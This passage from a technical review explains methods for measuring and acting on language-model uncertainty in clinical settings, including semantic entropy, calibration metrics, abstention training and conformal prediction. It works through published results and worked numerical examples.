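| Hedging words | 0.698 | 0.790 | 0.254 | 0.146 |

Listing alternatives helps because a model may express high confidence in several incompatible answers. A method called DiNCo corrects for this. If a model is 90% confident in 5 mg and 80% confident in 10 mg, DiNCo divides 0.9 by the total of 1.7 to get 53%. It then averages that figure with the share of samples that support 5 mg, so 60% support would give a final confidence of about 56%. In Wang and Zhang's tests, such hybrid methods performed well under most conditions, but no method was best under all of them.

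### Errors that the model repeats

If all ten samples recommend 50 mg, the semantic entropy is 0 whether the right dose is 50 mg or 5 mg. Drawing more samples would not help, because sampling measures how consistent the model's answers are, not whether they are correct.

Farquhar and colleagues say their method does not address errors that a model has learned from false training text, systematic failures of reasoning, or falsehoods that training has rewarded. This limit can be severe in critical use. Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 answers wrong, of which 12 vary from sample to sample and 8 do not. A perfect detector of varying answers would remove the 12 and leave 8 errors among 88 answers, or 9%. All 88 would have zero entropy, so a stricter threshold could not remove the remaining errors.

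High semantic entropy is a good reason to stop and check a model's answer, but low entropy is not enough to justify giving a drug. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* calls semantic entropy "readily usable as a safety gate in clinical workflows", which is too generous if the gate lets through every answer with low entropy. Better models will not necessarily remove the problem. Ou and colleagues found that larger models produced lower uncertainty estimates, which is an improvement only if accuracy rises to match.

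Some repeated errors depend on the wording of the question, so rephrasing it may expose them. Another option is to compare the answer with one from a different model. Wang and Zhang describe work in which even a weaker second model added useful information. But two models that learned the same misconception will agree on it. Catching that error requires outside evidence, such as a drug reference or a laboratory result.

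### Ensembles and Bayesian methods

Unlike sampling, which varies only the tokens chosen by a single model, an ensemble varies the model itself, classically by training several copies from different random starts. Bayesian methods similarly treat the parameters as uncertain and average over many plausible settings. One approximation that takes relatively little compute, Monte Carlo dropout, runs the model repeatedly with different parts randomly switched off.

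The attraction is that disagreement between versions can help separate missing knowledge from chance. For the versions' predicted probabilities,

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of each prediction + disagreement.

For example, two versions of a model might each estimate the probability of "yes" on a yes-or-no question. If both give 50%, the total entropy is ln 2, or about 0.69, and none of it comes from disagreement. If one gives 100% and the other 0%, the average is still 50% and the total entropy is still 0.69, but all of it comes from disagreement. More evidence might settle the second case, whereas the outcome in the first appears to be random.

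Liu and colleagues call Monte Carlo dropout computationally prohibitive for models with trillions of parameters, and classical ensembles require training every member in full. Two alternatives need less computation. LoRA ensembles train several small sets of added parameters, while other methods fit a range of plausible parameters around a finished model. Ou and colleagues still rate the computation required as high for LoRA ensembles and medium for the other methods. Both need access to the model's parameters, so customers of a closed model cannot use them. The members of a LoRA ensemble also share one pretrained model, so they are likely to repeat any falsehood it learned.

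### Classifiers that read internal activations

While producing an answer, a model computes lists of numbers, called activations or hidden states, at each of its layers. A small classifier can learn to predict from these whether the answer is right. Farquhar and colleagues trained one on the final hidden state, using questions with known answers. Once trained, such a classifier adds almost no computation. It can in principle detect errors the model makes repeatedly, because the answers it was trained on are labelled right or wrong.

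The classifier learns patterns from the questions it was trained on, and these may not carry over to others. Its average AUROC was 0.687, lower than semantic entropy's, and it did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset than the test questions. A hospital that trained one on cardiology questions would have to test it again before using it in oncology.

*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) proposes a classifier that estimates semantic entropy from the model's hidden states, which removes the need to sample ten answers each time. The classifier takes less compute, but because it estimates semantic entropy, it should also miss errors that the model repeats across samples.

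### Ranking answers and giving true probabilities

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing every confidence by ten leaves it unchanged but makes the confidences badly calibrated. Suppose three right answers have confidences of 90%, 80% and 60%, and two wrong ones have 70% and 50%. The right answer has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

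ECE and AUROC measure different things, so a method can do well on one and badly on the other. In Tao and colleagues' tests of GPT-4.1, token probabilities had the lowest (best) ECE of the three methods but also the lowest (worst) AUROC. Across models, the two measures were almost uncorrelated when confidence was inferred from the model's wording.

Many sampling scores, such as entropy, are not probabilities, so a user needs cases with known answers to convert them into a chance of error. For example, if 40% of past answers with entropy near 0.90 nats were wrong, a new answer with that entropy can be assigned a 40% risk of error. This conversion can fix calibration, but it cannot improve the ranking of answers if it always assigns a higher risk to a higher entropy. A hospital with labeled cases should therefore choose a measure mainly by how well it ranks answers and calibrate it afterwards.

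A respectable AUROC may still be too low for critical work. Semantic entropy, for example, has an AUROC of 0.79. If 20 of 100 answers were wrong, and the scores for right and wrong answers followed bell curves of equal width, catching 18 of the errors would mean also flagging about 45 of the 80 right answers. About 37 answers would pass, and 2 of them, or about 5%, would still be wrong.

The ranking can also fail when a user has to choose between answers. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which confidence scores that were well calibrated overall often failed to separate right from wrong answers to the same question. Such scores might show that cardiology questions are harder than skin questions but not help a user choose between two diagnoses for one patient.

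Wang and Zhang's results for Qwen3-30B, asked once for a percentage, show how far both measures can move when the questions change:

| Questions | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA (about a supplied passage) | 88% | 0.079 | 0.599 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 72% | 0.248 | 0.692 |
| HotpotQA (facts that need combining) | 35% | 0.582 | 0.705 |

If the model was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence was about 96%, 97% and 93%. It looked well calibrated on CoQA only because it usually answered correctly there, and its confidence was least useful on that dataset for telling right answers from wrong ones. A hospital should therefore test both calibration and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, using cases like its own.

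### Ambiguous questions, long answers and cost

Sampled answers can disagree because the question leaves out information, even when the model has learned every relevant fact. If a question about a dose omits the patient's age, half the samples might give the right dose for an adult and half the right dose for a child. The entropy is then high, and the remedy is to ask for the age. But every sample may instead give the adult dose, in which case the entropy is zero and the answer is dangerous for a child.

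One method that Liu and colleagues review generates several clarified versions of the question and answers each one. It then splits the entropy of the answers into variation within versions and variation between them, as is done with the members of an ensemble. If the answers agree within each version but differ between versions, the uncertainty comes from the question. If they differ as much within each version as between versions, clarifying the question won't help. The method depends on the model generating the clarification that matters.

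Grouping answers by meaning can go wrong. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model for the launch date of a television service, some answers were "1 October 1998" and others just "1998". The algorithm treated these as different meanings and flagged a likely confabulation, though both answers were right for most purposes.

Uncertainty is harder to measure in a long answer because one paragraph may contain nine true claims and one false one. Farquhar and colleagues tested a method for checking each claim separately on GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-known people. They split the text into 150 claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, sampled three new answers to each question, and averaged the entropy across each claim's questions. This method detected false claims better than asking the model whether each claim was true. But checking seven claims with two questions each would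 require 42 extra answers, plus the calls that extract the claims and write the questions.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) uses a simpler version that generates no questions. It draws 25 responses to the original prompt, sorts them by whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither, and computes the entropy across those three groups. As defined, this score has a serious flaw because it is zero even if all 25 responses contradict the claim or none of them mentions it. An invented detail that appears in only one answer could therefore look certain. Measuring the share of responses that support the claim would avoid this.

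Even for short answers, semantic entropy needs ten extra samples. Comparing them in pairs, in both directions, takes 18 checks if all ten agree and up to 90 if they all differ. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) proposes a Bayesian estimate that needs much less computation but still relies on answers from the model.

Whether repeated sampling is worth the extra computation depends on the model. Tao and colleagues left it out of their main comparison partly because of the computation required, but they tested it on the Qwen3 family by measuring how many of ten extra answers contradicted the original. For Qwen3-32B, sampling had an AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.705 for wording, and an ECE of 0.082, compared with 0.218. For Qwen3-4B, sampling lowered ECE from 0.328 to 0.258, but its AUROC was 0.735, slightly below the 0.743 for wording, which requires only one answer.

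## Can a model be made to hold back when it is unsure?

An uncertainty score prevents an error only if someone acts on it. A hospital, for example, can discard every answer whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold. Alternatively, the model itself can abstain when the risk of an error outweighs the value of a right answer. Users would then only have to tell the model how bad a mistake would be, but models released up to 2025 mostly changed their behavior little when told this. Researchers have since tried better prompts and, with more success, changes to training.

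### Telling a model what a mistake costs

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with the RiskEval framework. Each prompt stated the scoring, including an error penalty λ that ranged from 0.1 to 100. The confidence needed to justify answering was λ/(1 + λ), so it rose from 9% to 99% over that range. A model that followed the scoring would have gone from answering nearly everything to answering very little. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of extremely hard academic questions, the models abstained about as rarely at a penalty of 100 as at 0.1, and their stated confidence didn't change either.

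The results were almost the same when a second version of the prompt told the models to abstain if they weren't confident enough. The wording of the first version, which asked for "your best answer" straight after giving the scoring, may therefore explain only part of the results.

Wang and colleagues then applied the rule themselves, discarding every answer whose stated confidence fell below the threshold. To compare penalties of different sizes, they divided each score by 1 + λ. At high penalties, this normalized score is close to the negative of the fraction of all questions that the model answers wrongly. The table gives averages over penalties of 10 and above for five of the models on Humanity's Last Exam.

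| Model | Average stated confidence | Score when the model decides | Score with the outside threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning version | 76% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Qwen3-Next, reasoning version | 94% | −0.790 | −0.369 |

GPT-5-mini's score of −0.537 means it answered more than half the questions wrongly. The threshold prevented most of those errors, but all ten models still scored below zero, the score for abstaining on every question. They did so because their stated confidence was too high. At a penalty of 10, the rule accepts any answer with at least 91% confidence, and far too many of those answers were wrong.

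The same rule works when confidence is better calibrated. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-5-mini had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.087, compared with about 0.57 on Humanity's Last Exam. Averaged over all penalties, the threshold raised its score from 0.252 to 0.320 on GPQA Diamond and from −0.241 to −0.080 on Humanity's Last Exam. The tests were small, with only 128 questions from Humanity's Last Exam at each penalty, and newer models may behave differently.

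*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) reports a similar test on eleven models from 2024 and 2025. Each model answered 1,273 medical exam questions from MedQA under five scoring conditions, with "I don't know" among the options. No model chose it in about 70,000 answers, although the models got between 6% and 36% of the questions wrong. With a penalty of 25 points per wrong answer, even a model that gets 6% wrong averages 0.94 − 25 × 0.06 = −0.56 points per question.

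Models were more cautious on harder questions. On GPQA, GPT-4o abstained on 4.9% of questions when the prompt gave no penalty and on 20.8% when the penalty was 100. The four models that Kalai and colleagues tested on obscure facts also abstained more as the penalty rose. Models therefore do respond to penalties, but much less than the scoring warrants. In an example from Mohamadi and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 noted that an arithmetic question was ambiguous and drafted "I don't know" as the safest reply, but then gave a wrong number.

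### What a better prompt can change

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) got GPT-5 mini to abstain much more often without any training. Their prompt asks for a confidence score, states payoffs (+1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for abstaining), and lists five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. Whenever the model abstained, they made it guess, which showed whether it had withheld a right answer or a wrong one.

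The table shows the results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, whose questions are mainly about little-known facts. The last column applies I-CALM's payoffs to the other two columns.

| Method | Answer rate | Share of given answers that were wrong | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 97% | 53.3% | −0.05 |
| Instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain | 29% | 22.0% | 0.45 |
| Outside threshold on stated confidence | 56% | 32.3% | 0.37 |
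| I-CALM | 56% | 35.5% | 0.34 |
| Abstaining every time | 0% | – | 0.40 |

I-CALM withheld 64% of the answers that would have been wrong and kept 81% of those that would have been right. This was better than asking the question alone but slightly worse than the outside threshold. Under I-CALM's own payoffs, the model would still have done better by abstaining every time.

The plain instruction did best here, but its effect varied greatly between models. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 70% of the questions, while Llama-3-8B answered 0.2%. With I-CALM, the answer rates were closer together, at 71% and 45%. At these rates, I-CALM also led to fewer wrong answers than the outside threshold, with a small difference for Gemini and a difference of about six percentage points for Llama.

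A further experiment by Zong and colleagues largely reconciles these results with the apparently conflicting ones from RiskEval, which also tested GPT-5 mini. Raising the announced penalty for an error from 1 to 100 left the share of wrong answers at about 42%. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 cut it to 28.5%. GPT-5 mini therefore responded to the reward but hardly at all to the penalty, and RiskEval varied only the penalty.

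The model doesn't seem to be calculating the best policy from the payoffs, either. When abstaining earns 40 and a right answer earns 1, it should never answer, yet it still answered 68% of the questions it would have got right. A hospital that states in a prompt how harmful each kind of mistake is shouldn't expect the model to work out the right policy. It would do better to try several prompts on its own cases and choose one based on the resulting answer and error rates.

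### Scoring confidence by the decisions it supports

An outside threshold needs stated confidence that holds up at that threshold, and different users will set different ones. Wu and colleagues designed their Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS) for this problem. Suppose that users require different levels of confidence t before acting on an answer, with every level from 0 to 1 equally common. A user with threshold t gains 1 from acting on a right answer and loses t/(1 − t) from acting on a wrong one, which is the error penalty that makes t the correct threshold. If the model states confidence s, users with thresholds up to s act on the answer and the others ignore it. Adding up all their gains and losses gives

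score = s for a right answer, and s + ln(1 − s) for a wrong one.

A wrong answer lowers the score by 0.19 at 50% confidence, 1.40 at 90% and 3.62 at 99%, while a right answer never adds more than 1. Wu and colleagues prove that a model maximizes its expected score by stating its true probability of being right.

A model that always states zero confidence scores 0, because nobody acts on its answers. All twelve models in the study scored below 0 on the short factual questions of SimpleQA, though the larger ones scored above 0 on MedQA. On AIME, a mathematics competition, GPT-4o got 11.7% of the problems right and scored −5.06. It could score that low only by stating more than 99% confidence in some of its wrong answers.

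The standard version gives only a tenth of its weight to users who require more than 90% confidence. A hospital should therefore use Wu and colleagues' variant, which lets it give more weight to the thresholds that matter to it. They also found that asking the model for several candidate answers, or recalibrating its stated confidence afterwards, can reduce overconfidence.

### Training a model to state honest confidence

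Recalibration corrects a model's confidence after training. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead change the reward so that the model learns to state accurate confidence in the first place. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), starts from the 1-or-0 reward of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model also states a confidence q, and RLCR subtracts the squared error of that figure:

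reward = c − (q − c)², where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99. A wrong one earns −0.81 at 90% confidence and −0.01 at 10%.

If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

The last term is zero when the model states p, the true probability that its answer is right, and lowers the expected reward otherwise. An honest model's expected reward is therefore p². Because p² rises with p, the model also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right. If one answer has a 60% chance of being right and another has a 30% chance, stating those probabilities honestly gives expected rewards of 0.36 and 0.09. Claiming 90% confidence in the first answer lowers its expected reward to 0.27.

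The correctness term is essential because a model rewarded only for low confidence error could get a perfect score by giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods that rewarded only calibration carry this risk.

The choice of penalty matters too. The logarithmic score is another standard way to reward honest probabilities, but its penalty for a confident error has no upper limit. If it replaced the squared error, an honest model would expect

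p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

At p = 0.5 this comes to 0.50 − 0.69 = −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence scores 0, which is higher, and this holds whenever the model's best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. A larger reward for correctness would shrink that range but never remove it, because the logarithmic part falls infinitely steeply near p = 0. With a bounded penalty such as the squared error, a large enough reward for correctness removes the incentive to answer wrongly on purpose.

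Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require the model to combine facts from different paragraphs. They had removed one or both of the paragraphs containing those facts from two thirds of the questions, so low confidence was often warranted. They then tested the model on similar questions and on six datasets not used in training, which covered trivia, science, mathematics and everyday reasoning. The last two columns give ECE and AUROC.

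| Method | Accuracy on HotpotQA | HotpotQA | Unfamiliar datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 / 0.54 | 0.40 / 0.54 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 / 0.50 | 0.46 / 0.50 |
| RLVR with a second model that estimates confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 / 0.66 | 0.24 / 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 / 0.69 | 0.21 / 0.68 |

After reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model's stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR) made it informative but lowered accuracy by about one point. Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward rather than from having the model analyze its uncertainty. Asking the RLVR model for that analysis before it stated a confidence lowered its expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Leaving the analysis out of the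 RLCR model's output raised its ECE only from 0.03 to 0.09 and more than halved the length of its responses.

An ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still much too high for critical use. Confidence and accuracy differ by 21 points on average, so a user who sets a confidence threshold of 90% has little idea what error rate to expect. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several incompatible answers. RLCR's lead over a second model didn't hold on every test. After training on mathematics, both had an ECE of 0.10 on mathematics tests, but the second model's AUROC was 0.78 and RLCR's was 0.67.

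### Training a model to abstain

An RLCR model still answers every question and leaves the user to apply a confidence threshold. Mohamadi and colleagues instead train the model to decide whether to answer, using a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. During training, a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −λ. This scoring had little effect when it was stated in prompts, but here it changes the model's parameters.

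Mohamadi and colleagues first trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on logic puzzles about islanders who either always tell the truth or always lie. With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With a penalty of λ = 1, errors fell below 2%, and the model abstained on about 10% of the easy puzzles and 60% of the hard ones. With λ = 10, it abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles at one stage, but on only about 10% of them by the end of training. With λ = 20, they report that it ended up abstaining on everything, although one of their captions describes a milder effect.

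They then trained Qwen3.5-4B on the harder problems in MATH, a competition mathematics dataset, and Qwen3-1.7B on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. They also tested the medical models on MedQA, which they hadn't used in training. Each cell gives the answer rate, then the share of given answers that were right.

| Penalty in training | Confidence needed | MATH | MedMCQA | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
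| 0 | 0% | 99.9% / 88.6% | 100% / 50.1% | 100% / 52.5% |
| 1 | 50% | 93.9% / 93.3% | 53.8% / 59.3% | 75.6% / 56.6% |
| 2 | 67% | 91.8% / 93.4% | 21.1% / 75.5% | 26.0% / 72.8% |
| 5 | 83% | 87.0% / 94.0% | 7.3% / 87.0% | 5.6% / 85.7% |
| 10 | 91% | 65.6% / 95.8% | 0.4% / – | 0.5% / – |

On MATH, the first increase in the penalty, from 0 to 1, cut wrong answers from 11.4% of all problems to 6.3% and reduced right answers by less than one point. About 1.4 points of that improvement came from fewer badly formatted answers, which counted as wrong. The last increase, from 5 to 10, cut wrong answers from 5.2% to 2.75%, but right answers fell from 81.8% to 62.9% and the model abstained on 34% of the problems. It lost between seven and eight right answers for each error avoided, which is worthwhile if an error does ten times as much harm as a right answer does good, but not if it does only five times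 as much.

On the medical questions, the model knew too little to answer often. It could reach 87% accuracy only by answering about one question in fourteen, and at a penalty of 10 it answered almost none. Abstaining was the right policy, because at that penalty answering is worthwhile only above 91% accuracy, and no version of the model got more than 87% of its given answers right. Abstention training can't make a weak model useful, though it can keep it from doing harm. More encouragingly, the trained caution carried over to MedQA, whose questions are typically about ten times as long. Both datasets are multiple-choice exams, however, so this is little evidence that the caution would carry over to real patients' notes.

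The improvement came from training. Before any penalty training, raising the error penalty stated in the medical model's prompt from 1 point to 5 slightly lowered its abstention rate, from 6.6% to 5.9%, although a higher penalty should make a model abstain more often.

A hospital might want one model that adjusts to the stakes of each question. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to build one by varying the penalty during training on MATH and stating it in each prompt. The model's abstention rate rose with the penalty, but only by 8 percentage points across the range, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models. It behaved much like a model trained on the average penalty of 3.6. For now, a user would need a separate model for each level of risk.

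Mohamadi and colleagues also compared a model trained to abstain with Reinforced Hesitation against an RLCR model whose answers they filtered by the matching confidence threshold. At a penalty of 1, the two performed nearly equally. At a penalty of 10, both answered just under 3% of the problems wrong, but the Reinforced Hesitation model got 62.9% right and the filtered RLCR model got 42.7%. Many of RLCR's right answers had confidence just below the threshold. Mohamadi and colleagues trained both models themselves, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

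### Is it better to keep the decision outside the model?

Abstention training may do less to teach a model when to hold back than it appears to. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* that it can reduce errors either by making the model better at recognizing which questions to skip or by making it better at answering.

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. Applying a confidence threshold withholds 30 answers, 25 of them wrong, which leaves 15 errors among 70 answers, or 21%. A second model, trained to abstain, withholds answers to the same 30 questions but has also learned to answer 4 more of the remaining questions correctly. Its error rate is lower, at 11 in 70, or 16%, even though it is no better at abstaining.

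Zhang and colleagues found much the same pattern in practice when they tested TruthRL, which uses the same scoring as Reinforced Hesitation with λ = 1, on three models and three sets of factual questions. They compared it with thresholds applied to the original models, set so that both methods answered the same number of questions. The original models would have got 84.3% of the questions on which TruthRL abstained wrong, compared with 84.6% for a threshold on semantic entropy, which measures disagreement among repeated answers. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers.

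Zhang and colleagues trained a model purely for accuracy and added the confidence threshold afterwards, using a classifier that estimates confidence from the model's internal activations. At matched answer rates, this method's average error rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's, and 8.1 and 9.4 points lower than those of two other abstention-training methods, R-Tuning and UCPO. It beat TruthRL in only 17 of 27 comparisons, so those two are close. The bigger practical advantage is that the user can change the threshold at any time without retraining.

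The classifier still needs access to the model's activations and a set of questions with known answers. Training the model for accuracy often weakened its own confidence signals, so the classifier had to be refitted afterwards.

Two studies found different results on how well training can control the answer rate. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, TruthRL's answer rate barely moved when they retrained it with different rewards for abstaining. In Reinforced Hesitation, changing the penalty for errors moved the answer rate on medical questions from 100% to almost zero. In theory, a reward of r for abstaining, with a penalty of 1 for errors, sets the same threshold as a penalty of λ = (1 + r)/(1 − r) with no reward for abstaining. The range of rewards, the questions or the training settings may explain the difference in results. Until the cause is known, a buyer should measure a trained model's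 answer rate rather than infer it from the penalty.

The outside threshold looks like the better default for a user who has access to the model and a few hundred labeled cases. Trained abstention makes more sense when the user sees only the model's text and can't add software around it.

### Where trained caution falls short

Like RLVR, all of these training methods need answers that can be marked right or wrong. A long legal memo in which one of ten claims is false doesn't fit either label.

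The penalty is also the same for every error, however serious. A developer could assign different penalties to different errors, but would have to choose them before training, without knowing each user's circumstances.

Models also abstain on questions that they could answer. Mohamadi and colleagues took the problems on which each trained model usually abstained and checked how the model trained without a penalty did on them. On MATH, that model solved 88.5% of all problems but only 34% of those that the λ = 1 model skipped, so those abstentions were mostly warranted. But it solved 75% of the problems that the λ = 10 model skipped. On one logic puzzle, the model trained without a penalty was right every time, while the λ = 10 model abstained 72% of the time.

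The reasons models give for abstaining don't help much in judging whether the abstention was warranted. Mohamadi and colleagues read 44 abstentions on the logic puzzles. In 59% of them, the stated reason was time or effort, such as "This is taking too long." Only 14% described a dead end in the reasoning. The training prompt may partly explain this, because it included an instruction to abstain if the model couldn't reach a clear answer within a length limit. But the wording was similar whether the abstention prevented a wrong answer or withheld a right one, so a doctor who reads "this is too complex" can't tell whether the case is hard or the model stopped just before reaching the answer.

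Users can also undo the caution by asking again, because a model that abstains once may answer on the next attempt. Mohamadi and colleagues present this as a way to recover useful answers. When they let the λ = 1 model try each logic puzzle up to 64 times, stopping at its first answer, right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, but wrong answers also rose, from 3% to 7%.

Passing the abstentions to less cautious models has a similar effect. On MATH, each problem went first to the λ = 10 model and then, if it abstained, to models trained with lower and lower penalties. The full chain got 90% of the problems right and 10% wrong, compared with 2.75% wrong for the first model alone. Leaving out the last model, which was trained without a penalty, cut wrong answers to 6.9% and lowered the share of right answers by only 1.4 points. In a clinic, software that automatically retries after "I don't know"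 could raise the error rate in the same way without anyone noticing.

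## Can a limit on the error rate be guaranteed?

Unlike a confidence threshold, conformal prediction can guarantee a limit on the error rate even when the model is poorly calibrated. It uses past cases with known answers to build a list of possible answers (a prediction set) that contains the true one in a chosen share of new cases, such as 90%. Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators began developing the method in the late 1990s. Researchers have since adapted it to long written answers and to errors that differ in severity.

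### How split conformal prediction works

The most common version, split conformal prediction, sets aside cases not used to train the model. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains it for a model that helps doctors diagnose. Suppose a hospital has 99 past patients with confirmed diagnoses and wants 90% coverage, so the acceptable miss rate α is 10%.

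1. Give each past patient a score, which is 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the true diagnosis. A high score means that the model thought the truth unlikely.
2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of past patients. Here that is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the 90th smallest score becomes the cut-off. Say it is 0.85.
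3. For a new patient, list every diagnosis with a score of 0.85 or less, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%.

If the model gives a new patient a 62% chance of pneumonia, 21% of heart failure and 9% of a clot in the lung, the list contains pneumonia and heart failure. The list has only one diagnosis if the model gives that diagnosis a 95% chance, but it may have five in a puzzling case. Choosing a treatment from the list requires a separate decision rule, and such lists may or may not improve doctors' decisions.

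The guarantee comes from ranking the new patient's score with the other 99, from lowest to highest. If nothing sets the new patient apart from the old ones, that score is equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. When it is, it doesn't exceed the cut-off, and the true diagnosis is on the list.

This argument doesn't depend on how good the model is. A model that assigned probabilities to ten diagnoses at random would still reach 90% coverage, but its lists would contain nine diagnoses on average. In *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) call the choice of score the most important decision in applying the method, because a poor score makes the lists too long to be useful.

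The score can come from the model's own probabilities, its stated confidence, or agreement among repeated samples. The last two options help users of closed models. But of the four conformal methods for language models that Liu and colleagues list, three need access to the model's internals, and all four need several generated answers per question.

### What the guarantee assumes

Past and new cases must be exchangeable, which means that any ordering of the 100 patients would have been equally probable. Independent draws from one population meet this condition. A hospital breaks it by calibrating on winter patients and using the model in summer, or by consulting the model only about hard cases. The model must also stay the same, so if the provider replaces it, the hospital has to score its past patients again.

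High coverage requires many past cases. For 99.9% coverage with 500 past cases, the position in step 2 is 501 × 0.999, which rounds up to 501. There is no 501st score, so only a list of every possible answer guarantees 99.9% coverage. A usable cut-off requires at least 999 cases. With exactly 999, the cut-off is the largest score, so one past patient with a wrongly recorded diagnosis could determine the cut-off for everyone.

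The promised 90% is also an average over the sets of past cases a hospital might have collected. Hullman and colleagues note that the deviation from the target shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. If the cases are independent and no scores tie, a hospital's actual coverage has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points with 99 cases and about 1 point with 999. A hospital with an unlucky set of 99 cases might cover only 85% of its patients for as long as it keeps that cut-off.

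### From multiple choice to long answers

Split conformal prediction works unchanged on multiple-choice questions because the model can score every option. An open question has too many possible answers to score, and a doctor could not use a list of a thousand alternative paragraphs. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) therefore proposes a method called conformal factuality, which keeps a single answer and deletes its doubtful claims.

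A language model first splits each past answer into claims, and a person marks each claim true or false. Each claim then gets a confidence score. Mohri and Hashimoto got their best results by generating five alternative answers and counting how many contained the claim. For each past answer, the method records the highest score of any false claim, because a filter must delete every claim up to that score to leave only true ones.

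With 99 past answers and a target of 80%, the cut-off is the 80th smallest of these recorded scores. If that score is 0.7, the filter deletes every claim in a new answer that scores 0.7 or less. By the same counting argument, there is at least an 80% chance that this deletes the highest-scoring false claim, in which case no false claims remain.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested this on GPT-4's biographies of 50 people. Only about a quarter of the original biographies were free of false claims. The filter raised that to about 80% and kept around half the claims. In a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, for example, it deleted his birth date and award nominations but kept his work for *The Globe and Mail*.

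An empty answer counts as correct under the guarantee because it contains no false claims. A method can therefore meet a high correctness target by deleting everything, so the share of content lost matters as much as the guarantee.

### How much content does the guarantee cost?

*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues, 2026) measured both on a larger scale. Each model wrote 300 long answers on each of eight topics, such as cities, movies and inventions. GPT-4o labeled the claims in these answers true or false. In a check of 40 claims, its labels mostly matched people's, and most of the disagreements were true claims it had marked false.

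The researchers compared six ways of scoring claims and used the best one, which estimates uncertainty about a claim's content from token probabilities. They used 70% of the answers to set a single cut-off for all topics and tested it on the other 30%, repeating this with 100 random splits. They aimed for 80% of the filtered answers to contain no false claims. The first two rows below are averages of the published results for the eight topics.

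| | Mistral 7B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered answers with no false claims | 80% | 80% |
| Claims removed | 84% | 83% |
| True claims removed | 82% | 81% |
| Claims left per answer | 3.7 | 4.6 |

The filter met its target but removed most of the useful content. Judging by how a random score performed, about 81% of Mistral's claims were true before filtering, and the filter deleted 82% of those. The target is demanding because an answer with even one false claim counts as a failure. Mistral's answers averaged more than 20 claims. If each claim independently had an 81% chance of being true, fewer than 1 in 100 answers of that length would be free of errors.

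Mohri and Hashimoto lost far less content with GPT-4. A stronger model or a better score may explain this, but the two studies differ in too many ways to tell.

The filter can remove too much of an answer even when the model has reliable documents. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the model reference texts that contained or implied the answer. At high factuality targets, the filter still left many answers empty or too thin to answer the question. Letting the scorer see the reference text helped it keep more true claims. A small model trained to judge whether a text supports a claim matched or outperformed much larger language models that were asked for a confidence score. A hospital with a trusted drug reference could therefore use a small model to filter claims, as long as the reference covers the question.

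Deleting claims one at a time can also leave an incoherent answer. For example, a filter might remove only the first half of "her kidneys are healthy, so the full dose is safe". *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) avoids this by keeping a claim only if the claims it depends on are kept too. But as *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) points out, this requires a correct map of these dependencies, which may not be available.

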